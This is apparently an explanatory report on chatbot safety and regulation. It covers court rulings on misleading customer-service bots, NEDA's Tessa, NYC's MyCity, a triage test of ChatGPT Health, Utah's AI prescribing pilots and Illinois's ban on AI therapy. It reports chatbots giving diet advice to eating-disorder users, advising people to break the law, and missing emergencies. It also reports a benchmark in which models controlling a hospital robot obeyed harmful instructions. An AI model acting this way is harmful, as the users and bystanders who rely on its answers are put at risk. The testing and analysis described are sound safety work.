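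California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027, according to toynews-online.biz. The state has also been restricting children's use of chatbots in general. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws on children and technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

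Other states are under pressure to act. Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* proposes a model bill that would prohibit all AI toys. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that in December consumer advocates renewed their calls for state bans. Coleman (2026), in *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season*, reports that both governors and retailers are cracking down on the toys.

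A pause on sales, like Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat, removes the need to judge individual replies. It also gives researchers time to study the toys before many more children own one. But it blocks good toys along with bad ones, and a family that wants help with a second language may turn to a general chatbot with no protections for small children.

The effect of the pause will depend largely on how regulators decide whom a toy is for. Kumma came without an age range, and Amazon kept selling AI companions marketed to adults after it removed the children's toys. A seller could try to avoid the pause by marketing a talking bear to adults. A pause on sales also doesn't change how toys that families already own behave, so their safety will still depend on the toymaker and the company that supplies the model.

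## Customer-service and public-information chatbots

When an airline or a city puts a chatbot on its website, the usual harm is that people trust a wrong answer because it comes from the organisation. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay compensation for such an answer in 2024, and in 2026 a German court held a cosmetic clinic responsible for its chatbot's false claims. Both companies had accurate information elsewhere on their websites. The eating-disorder charity NEDA and New York City each withdrew a chatbot that had given bad advice.

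### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The website's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer had linked to the correct policy.

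Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase that later accounts often misattribute to the airline. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that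 Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another.

The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, based on the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the estimated bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision does not depend on how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about this, and Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it may well have been scripted. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

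The Air Canada ruling is a modest precedent. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* suggests that small-claims courts probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, citing contract terms without supplying them. A company that produced its terms and showed how it had tested its chatbot would have a better chance of winning.

### The German rulings of 2026

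On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar conclusion about a chatbot that did use AI. It ruled against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The chatbot on Aesthetify's website had described the company's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither had completed specialist training.

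Aesthetify said an outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's own material, such as website texts and answers to common questions. None of that material contained the false claim. If this account is right, the chatbot generated a false qualification despite having accurate sources.

| Company's argument | Answer in Moffatt | Answer in Hamm |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot, not the company, is responsible | It is part of the company's website | It is a technical tool under the company's control |
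| The correct information was elsewhere on the site | Customers need not check one page against another | Nothing shows that users routinely check |
| People know that AI makes mistakes | Not argued | Many people trust machines more than humans |
| Another firm built the chatbot | Not argued | The company answers for its contractor |

The court's main evidence of control was how easily Aesthetify had fixed the problem. After a warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally about specialists and added a filter to remove "Facharzt", the German word for a specialist. The court reasoned that Aesthetify could have done this before launch, since patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications. But the filter would also block true answers about the genuine specialists the website had advertised among the clinic's current and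 former staff.

The consumer association did not have to prove that anyone had lost money, because it wanted an order to stop the false claims. The court granted the order, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

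On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI search summaries, which it treated as Google's own content, unlike ordinary search results. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision similar to the Canadian and Hamm rulings as of June. It notes that California now bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation or argue that others share the blame.

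Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that companies should answer for their chatbots as they do for their employees. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by replacing its staff with less reliable software. They accept that some chatbots would then cost too much to run. That seems fair for an airline, which saves money by using a chatbot, but it is a harder choice for a charity whose users might otherwise get no answer.

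### Tessa and the vendor's upgrade

Aesthetify could tell its contractor to change the chatbot, but the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, says it did not know that its chatbot, Tessa, had changed.

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa with NEDA's funding to help prevent eating disorders in women at risk. A company called X2AI, later renamed Cass, ran it. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) explains that people wrote Tessa's replies in advance and the program chose among them by following rules. Even so, not every reply was suitable. When one user wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

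The researchers found such failures by reading transcripts every month. Over six months, they reviewed up to 52,129 user comments in no more than 60 hours. They replaced cheerful stock replies with more neutral ones and used software that detected a user's tone to choose a better response. In the last 26,305 comments, they found only a few minor errors.

Tessa's tone detection software only helped select a reply that a person had already written, though *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it meant Tessa was never truly rule-based. The important change was the question-and-answer feature that Cass added in 2022, which could generate new replies.

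Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in March 2023, NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the service and expand its use of Tessa. In May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot, and it gave her advice on losing weight and cutting calories. Such advice may be harmless to many people, but it can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots.

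In a statement to Cheddar for *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said that its arrangement with Cass allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming" and that someone had hacked the chatbot. NEDA later changed its explanation, saying that Cass had added the feature without its knowledge or approval. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the feature.

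NEDA had already forwarded a complaint in October 2022 that Tessa was encouraging users to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said that this reply was scripted, but one of Tessa's designers denied it. He also said that in early 2023 NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, NEDA had a reason, months before Maxwell's test, to ask what had changed.

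Rauws told The New York Times (*A Wellness Chatbot Is Offline After Its ‘Harmful’ Focus on Weight Loss*, 2023) that the feature had broken its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. Tessa received 28,000 messages over the weekend before the shutdown. If each had led to a generated answer, about 28 answers would have broken the guidelines at that rate, though many of the people writing were probably testing the chatbot.

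NEDA's evidence that Tessa was safe came from the scripted version, so it provided little evidence that the upgraded one was safe. A deployer can reduce the risk from upgrades by requiring the vendor to get approval for changes. It can also send the chatbot the same risky questions every week and compare the answers. For Tessa, an obvious test would have been to ask how to lose weight as a user with an eating disorder. These checks need staff, however, and NEDA was closing its helpline. A deployer also can't refuse every change, since model providers eventually retire old versions.

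### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. It used Microsoft's AI service and more than 2,000 city web pages. At a panel in March 2024, the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government."

Later that month, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that users would break the law if they followed some of the chatbot's advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) recounts that the chatbot told users that employers could take workers' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Moffatt was himself harmed by trusting Air Canada's chatbot, but much of the harm from this advice would fall on workers and tenants who had never used MyCity.

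The city kept the chatbot online, and Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. The page already warned about incorrect or harmful content. The city now labeled the chatbot "a beta product" more prominently and told users not to treat its replies as legal or professional advice. But the chatbot's answers were still inconsistent with the page. When The Markup asked whether it could use the chatbot for professional business advice, the chatbot answered yes.

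The city later corrected some answers and appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) found that the chatbot was still unreliable. When auditors asked about business waste, it replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was.

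The city's technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors calculated 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025 by counting every question asked, and noted that the office had left out answers it thought had "Room for Improvement". They also pointed out that 50 of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August gave it a bad rating. That is weak evidence, since users had asked more than 2,200 questions and unhappy people are probably more likely to leave a rating. But comparing the complaints with all the questions, as the office preferred, would count everyone who gave no feedback as satisfied. Neither method measures how often the chatbot advised someone to break the law.

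In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and proposed scrapping it to save money. He put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### The usual safeguards and their limits

The most common safeguard is to restrict answers to approved documents. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model with instructions to use nothing else. The British government uses this approach for GOV.UK Chat, which it launched in May 2026. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the chatbot uses only guidance published on the government's website.

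This makes an answer easier to check but does not ensure it is right. The search can find the wrong page, or the model can add something the page does not contain. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* warns that an answer can also state a general rule correctly but leave out the exception that applies to the user. Such omissions are hard to notice because everything in the answer may be true.

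A narrow scope gives the organisation fewer answers to check. Tessa's original programme had an introduction and eight scripted conversations, so a small team could review it. Business advice is broader than it sounds. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) estimates that a chatbot like MyCity would have to respect about 2,000 separate legal provisions. Strict limits also block legitimate questions, as when MyCity refused to answer people who asked about rubbish collection.

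For questions outside that scope, the chatbot can hand the user over to staff. This works when the user asks for a person or the system detects that it cannot answer. It does little when the chatbot states a wrong answer confidently, because the user has no reason to ask for a person and the system detects no problem. The employee also needs to know what the chatbot wrote. Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat to ask about the discount, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against claims after travel.

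*Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a study of a city-services chatbot in the Atlanta area, found that users got no follow-up through it and could not see case information that officials could provide. Handing questions over to staff is also expensive. The tax charity LITRG reports in *New GOV.UK chatbot* that British government helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. GOV.UK Chat is meant to reduce that number, but it won't save much if it passes on too many questions.

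Logging lets an organisation find mistakes that users did not notice and settle disputes about what the chatbot wrote. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, but many customers would not. Tessa's designers needed little time to read its logs, but they were experts in the subject. A reviewer without legal training could easily have approved MyCity's wrong advice on tips. Logs can also contain very private information, especially in a service for people with eating disorders.

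Disclaimers are easy to add but probably the weakest of these measures. A shop owner who has to check every answer against the law saves little time by asking the chatbot. The legal value of disclaimers is less clear. Neither the Canadian case nor the Hamm case was decided on the basis of a prominent warning beside the chatbot, so a company could still argue that such a warning made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. Even if that argument succeeded, a warning to an employer would not protect the worker who loses tips.

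An organisation can also withdraw the chatbot. NEDA did so within a day of receiving Maxwell's screenshots, but New York took almost two years after the first reports. Withdrawal prevents new mistakes but doesn't correct advice already given, so the organisation may need its logs to work out whom to warn. Some users will also turn to general-purpose assistants, which people already consult about taxes and benefits (*CIVI*, 2026). A temporary shutdown, like Aesthetify's, gives the organisation time to fix and test the chatbot before it answers anyone else.

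## Chatbots that give medical and mental-health help

A chatbot's wrong answer about an asthma attack can delay treatment that someone needs within hours, a more serious harm than the money a customer may lose through an airline chatbot's mistake. OpenAI, Utah and Illinois have handled this risk differently. OpenAI added a health feature, ChatGPT Health, and told users that it does not replace a doctor. In an independent test, the feature missed about half of the emergencies, though most of the misses came from one asthma case. Utah lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe certain medicines while doctors check the results, but these pilots are still too small to rule out rare errors. Illinois bans AI therapy, though the ban may not cover products that avoid the word "therapy".

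### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is a separate space within ChatGPT where users can ask about their health and connect their medical records or fitness apps. It can then explain a blood test or help someone prepare for an appointment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced it on 7 January for a small group of early users, with wider access planned within weeks. By then, more than 230 million people were asking ChatGPT about health every week.

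Most of the protections OpenAI announced concern privacy. Health chats have their own memory and extra encryption, and OpenAI does not use them to train its main models. ChatGPT can bring context from ordinary chats into Health, but it does not bring information from Health into ordinary chats. This should keep a diagnosis from appearing in an unrelated chat, but it does not improve the medical advice.

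OpenAI relies on training and testing to manage the quality of the advice. Over two years, more than 260 physicians commented on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. OpenAI also scores the model on its own test, HealthBench, using criteria that physicians wrote.

OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also says that physicians helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. Deciding how soon a patient needs care, known as triage, is a medical judgement. Someone with chest pain who reads that they can wait until next week to see a clinician may well do so despite the disclaimer.

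### Whether it recognises emergencies

Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 replies. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had already set the correct level for each case.

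In the cases with a single correct answer, it did best in the middle of the range and worst at the extremes.

| Correct advice | Replies that gave it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% | Advised seeing a doctor |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | Few mistakes |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 77% | Varied |
| Go to the emergency department | 48% | Advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours |

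The bottom row drew the most attention, but it covers only 64 replies about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and the diabetic emergency in 5 of 32. In the asthma case, it identified a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but dismissed it. In an extra test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such mistakes in 128 replies. Including those replies would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17%, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The asthma result is still alarming because the model made the same mistake almost every time.

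OpenAI told NBC News that it welcomed the research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that making the model choose one level ruled out the more qualified advice it might give in an open conversation. But real conversations also make the task harder. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes another study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice by itself but became much less accurate when people supplied the information. Some left out symptoms, and others misread the reply.

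A later test of ordinary chatbots had better results. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 replies to high-risk questions about breathing problems. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The test used different questions and did not include ChatGPT Health, so it does not show that OpenAI has fixed the asthma problem.

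Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a suicide helpline, was unreliable. For a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and a specific method, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when the prompt contained only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Across a wider set of 14 prompts about suicidal thoughts, only four ever triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for those who did.

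The replies without a helpline banner still advised the 27-year-old to see a clinician within a day or two, which the physicians considered acceptable. But a blood test is irrelevant to whether someone needs a helpline. The extra text may have interfered with whatever system triggers the banner, which would be a particular weakness in a product that invites people to upload test results.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

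Utah has taken a narrower approach. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company while it tests a product. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

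The first company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. A patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). In April, Utah approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric medicines for stable patients. Legion's AI cannot change a dose or renew controlled drugs (PYMNTS, *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*). It must hand the case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

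Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October, goes further because its AI issues first prescriptions. It is limited to adults with mild to moderate acne and to treatments applied to the skin. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a human doctor.

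All three pilots reduce the doctors' role in stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor checks before the prescription goes out | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks every case afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Up to 500 patients |
| Later oversight | The AI calls a clinician when its rules require it | Monthly random sample | 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

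Doctronic's separate count for each group of medicines is sensible, because a good record on blood-pressure tablets says little about antidepressants.

The companies must also meet targets before they move to the next stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's AI to agree with doctors in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that Nolla needs 95% agreement, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so it cannot reach the third before the end of December.

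### What each stage can detect

In Nolla's first stage, two doctors independently review each prescription and can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. They should notice if the AI misreads a photo or chooses an unsuitable cream. But if they see only what the patient gave the app, they will miss whatever the patient left out, such as a pregnancy. They may also tend to approve a reasonable-looking plan they would not have written.

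In the second stage, a doctor may find a mistake up to a week after the AI has issued the prescription. That delay is tolerable for an acne cream, which is easy to stop using, but harder to justify for some medicines on Doctronic's list, which includes a drug for heart failure. The second stage does allow more time to see what happens to patients, which is useful because acne treatments often take two or three months to work.

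Neither stage includes enough patients to reveal rare errors reliably. If an error affects a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| How often the error happens | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

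These are the chances that an error occurs, and a doctor still has to notice it. Even if no errors were recorded in 500 patients, the true error rate could still be about 1 in 170. The 95% target is also fairly loose, because an AI that would agree with doctors on 92% of all patients has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100 by luck.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said in KSL's article *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot. A test of that size could reveal much rarer errors than a smaller test could, if the cases resembled those of real patients and the correct answers were known.

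In the third stage, the doctors see much less. If Nolla wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them was wrong, a 10% sample would have only a one-in-ten chance of including it, so the doctors would need about ten months on average to find the first mistake this way. Reviewing every side effect will catch some errors sooner, but it won't catch the error when a patient's rash was never acne and the patient stops using the app.

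This is probably enough for acne, because most mistakes will be mild. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control, where a rare error could cause a blood clot. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence that the system is safe for birth control.

### Early results and criticism

Nolla's pilot is too new to have useful results, but Utah has released some for Doctronic. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals in the first five months, a rate that would have failed the test Utah set for Legion. Doctronic has claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events. The two agreement rates may cover different periods or count disagreements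 differently.

Nonalgorithmic, citing an October investigation published by the radio station KUER, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, with both reviewing doctors disagreeing with the AI. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the renewals for the state. Calculating an error rate would require knowing how many they have checked. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that earlier reported incidents ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk".

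Doctors' organisations have objected from early on. Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied in April that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer at the time, but it does not cover the later stages, which are the point of the pilot. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) asked the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Utah seems to have learned from the dispute, since it included board members when it developed Nolla's pilot.

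The most serious criticism is that Doctronic's AI may not have access to the patient data it needs. Patients taking some medicines on its list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

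In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records. It compared the information Doctronic has with what American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair, because a doctor in a walk-in clinic may not have the full record either, but that doctor can order an overdue blood test before renewing. A simpler fix might be for Doctronic to ask for the date and result of the last test, and to refer anyone who cannot answer to a clinician.

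The same researchers object to Doctronic's terms of service, which cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. Utah was stricter with Nolla. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. It also bars the company from selling patients' data or implying that the state endorses its product.

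### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes if they remain responsible for the result. They need the client's written consent if the AI records or transcribes a session. AI can also draft a treatment plan, but the therapist must review and approve it.

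A therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law therefore rules out a pilot like Utah's, since a therapy chatbot would be illegal even if a therapist read every message afterwards.

Nevada passed a similar law in 2025 that bars companies from claiming their AI can provide professional mental-health care. Utah adopted lighter rules the same year. Mental-health chatbots there must disclose that they are AI, and their makers face limits on advertising and on selling users' health information.

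The Illinois law exempts peer support, religious counselling, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A company could therefore call its chatbot a "wellness coach", promise to help users feel calmer, and argue that it sells self-help. That argument may not always succeed, because the law defines therapy broadly enough to include services that improve someone's mental health. But the state would have to show that a friendly conversation about sadness was treatment.

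The ban gives companies a reason to avoid clinical staff and methods. It clearly covers a company that employs psychologists, follows an established therapy and openly says so, but it may not cover a companion app with no clinical staff, even though a depressed user could tell both chatbots the same things. The law's defenders can reasonably answer that the word "therapist" makes people trust a product more, so a company that uses it should have a licensed person behind the product. Banning false claims would achieve much of that without also banning supervised trials.

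### The FDA's position

The FDA also pays close attention to what a company claims about its product. It regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would need the agency's authorisation, while one sold as a way to relax probably would not. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment therefore serves both a medical and a regulatory purpose.

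When the FDA's outside advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices that use generative AI, the agency had not authorised any. Its approach in 2026 has been permissive. Gizmodo reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, said early in the year that some software could provide health information without FDA regulation. The agency has also decided not to intervene in Utah. As a result, the states are setting many of the limits, and a product that is illegal in Illinois may be legal in a neighbouring state.

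### Access to care or proof first

The best argument for releasing these tools early is that many people have no doctor to turn to instead. Up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate mental-health care, according to state figures that PYMNTS cites. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines leads to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. Even Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real".

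An AI that makes occasional mistakes could still save lives if patients would otherwise run out of heart medicine. But companies have to show that they reach those patients. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic requires internet access and photos of old medicine labels, which could exclude people who struggle with technology. A useful trial would test whether patients with access to the service go without their medicines less often than similar patients without access, because the AI's rate of agreement with doctors does not measure this.

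Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that health chatbots may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. People who cannot see a doctor are the least likely to have someone to notice a chatbot's mistake. Eating-disorder patients had little protection when Tessa began to give diet advice, even though a specialist charity was offering the chatbot.

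The amount of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake can do and how soon someone would notice it. Nolla's staged release seems reasonable for acne. A chatbot that claims to treat depression should first go through a clinical trial, because a patient who gets worse may stop replying. A few doctors can test whether a health chatbot recognises an asthma attack by marking its answers to written cases, without involving patients. OpenAI could publish such results before each release without delaying anyone's care for long.

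## Why the same model needs different controls in different applications

A chatbot that underestimates the severity of an asthma attack is more dangerous to a patient alone at home than to one whose doctor is in the room. The same mistake by the same model can do more harm in one application than in another. Application developers also change a model's behaviour when they train it further or connect it to their own documents, so the provider's safety scores may not hold for the finished product, which needs to be tested as well.

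### What varies between applications

The cases differ in six main ways.

| What varies | Contrast between cases | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Who the users are | Adults use ChatGPT, small children talk to Kumma | Which subjects the chatbot should discuss |
| How long they talk | An airline's customer asks a few questions, a Character.AI user may talk for months | Whether tests on single messages are enough |
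| What the application knows about them | ChatGPT can use notes from earlier chats, a public website may see only one question | Whether it can notice a risk that builds up |
| Who sees the output | ChatGPT answers in private, Grok posted images under the victim's own photo | Whether a check has to come before the reply appears |
| Whether the system can act | Tessa could only write, Nolla's AI issues prescriptions | Which actions need approval |
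| Who can step in | Doctors can stop Nolla's first prescriptions, nobody gets an alert about a teenager without a linked parent | Whether anyone can correct a mistake in time |

These factors affect one another. For example, long conversations are less worrying when a parent can read the transcripts, as Curio's customers can, than when even the user's therapist doesn't know about the app.

A system that can act needs controls that a chatbot does not. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in a system that can change a database. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions,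 such as telling it to ignore an emergency alarm, and on average 54.4% of the responses broke medical ethics. The median rate of such responses was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models with published weights.

The models refused plausible instructions less often than openly destructive ones. One instruction, given with no indication of who was speaking, was to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine. That may be right if a doctor orders it but dangerous if a visitor does. A hospital could deal with this outside the model by limiting which machines the robot can touch and requiring staff to approve any change.

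### One question about a painkiller

The right answer to "How much paracetamol can I safely take?" depends on the application. Paracetamol, a common painkiller also sold as Panadol or Tylenol, is safe for most people at the dose on the packet but dangerous in overdose.

A chatbot for adults should answer a question about a drug's maximum dose, because a refusal would leave people guessing. It can give the maximum on the packet, warn that some cold remedies contain the same drug, and suggest that anyone with liver disease ask a pharmacist first. But if the user wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die, the chatbot should withhold the figure, respond to the distress and refer them to a crisis service.

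The chatbot should usually help on a teenager's account too, since a 16-year-old with a headache has an ordinary reason to ask. It should point to the instructions for the user's age and suggest checking with a parent or pharmacist. It should also need less evidence of distress before it asks whether the user is safe.

A nurse's reference tool should give the exact dose for the patient's age, weight and condition, and link to the hospital's own guidelines. If the nurse leaves out the weight, the tool should prompt the nurse for it. Advising the nurse to consult a professional would be useless, and refusing to answer could delay treatment.

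A toy should not tell a child how much medicine to take. It should tell the child never to take medicine without a grown-up and to get a grown-up now, because a small child who asks may be holding the bottle. If the child has already swallowed some, the toy should urge them to get an adult immediately, and the toymaker's software should alert the parent.

One model could give all four answers if the application specified who was asking. The model can't reliably determine this on its own. Anyone can claim to be a nurse in a public chatbot, but a hospital login confirms that the user is one. A 14-year-old who registered as an adult will probably get the adult's answer.

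*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tests its chatbots. One sample question is whether it is safe to take Panadol with an antihistamine, which the paper classes as a request for medical advice that many government chatbots should decline. A pharmacy's chatbot should answer the same question.

### One failure rate, four totals

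Even if all four applications gave bad answers equally often, the total harm would differ. A rough estimate is:

**expected harm = users × exposures per user × failure rate × harm per failure**

An exposure is an occasion when the failure could happen, in this case a question about the dose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) define it more exactly, multiplying the probability of each possible reply by the loss it would cause and adding up the results.

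The figures below are invented and use a rate of one bad answer in 1,000 for every application. One point of harm is the average harm from a bad answer to an adult.

| Application | Users | Questions per user per year | Bad answers per year | Harm per bad answer | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult chatbot | 100 million | 2 | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 |
| Teenagers' accounts | 10 million | 1 | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 |
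| Nurse's tool | 50,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 3 | 30,000 |
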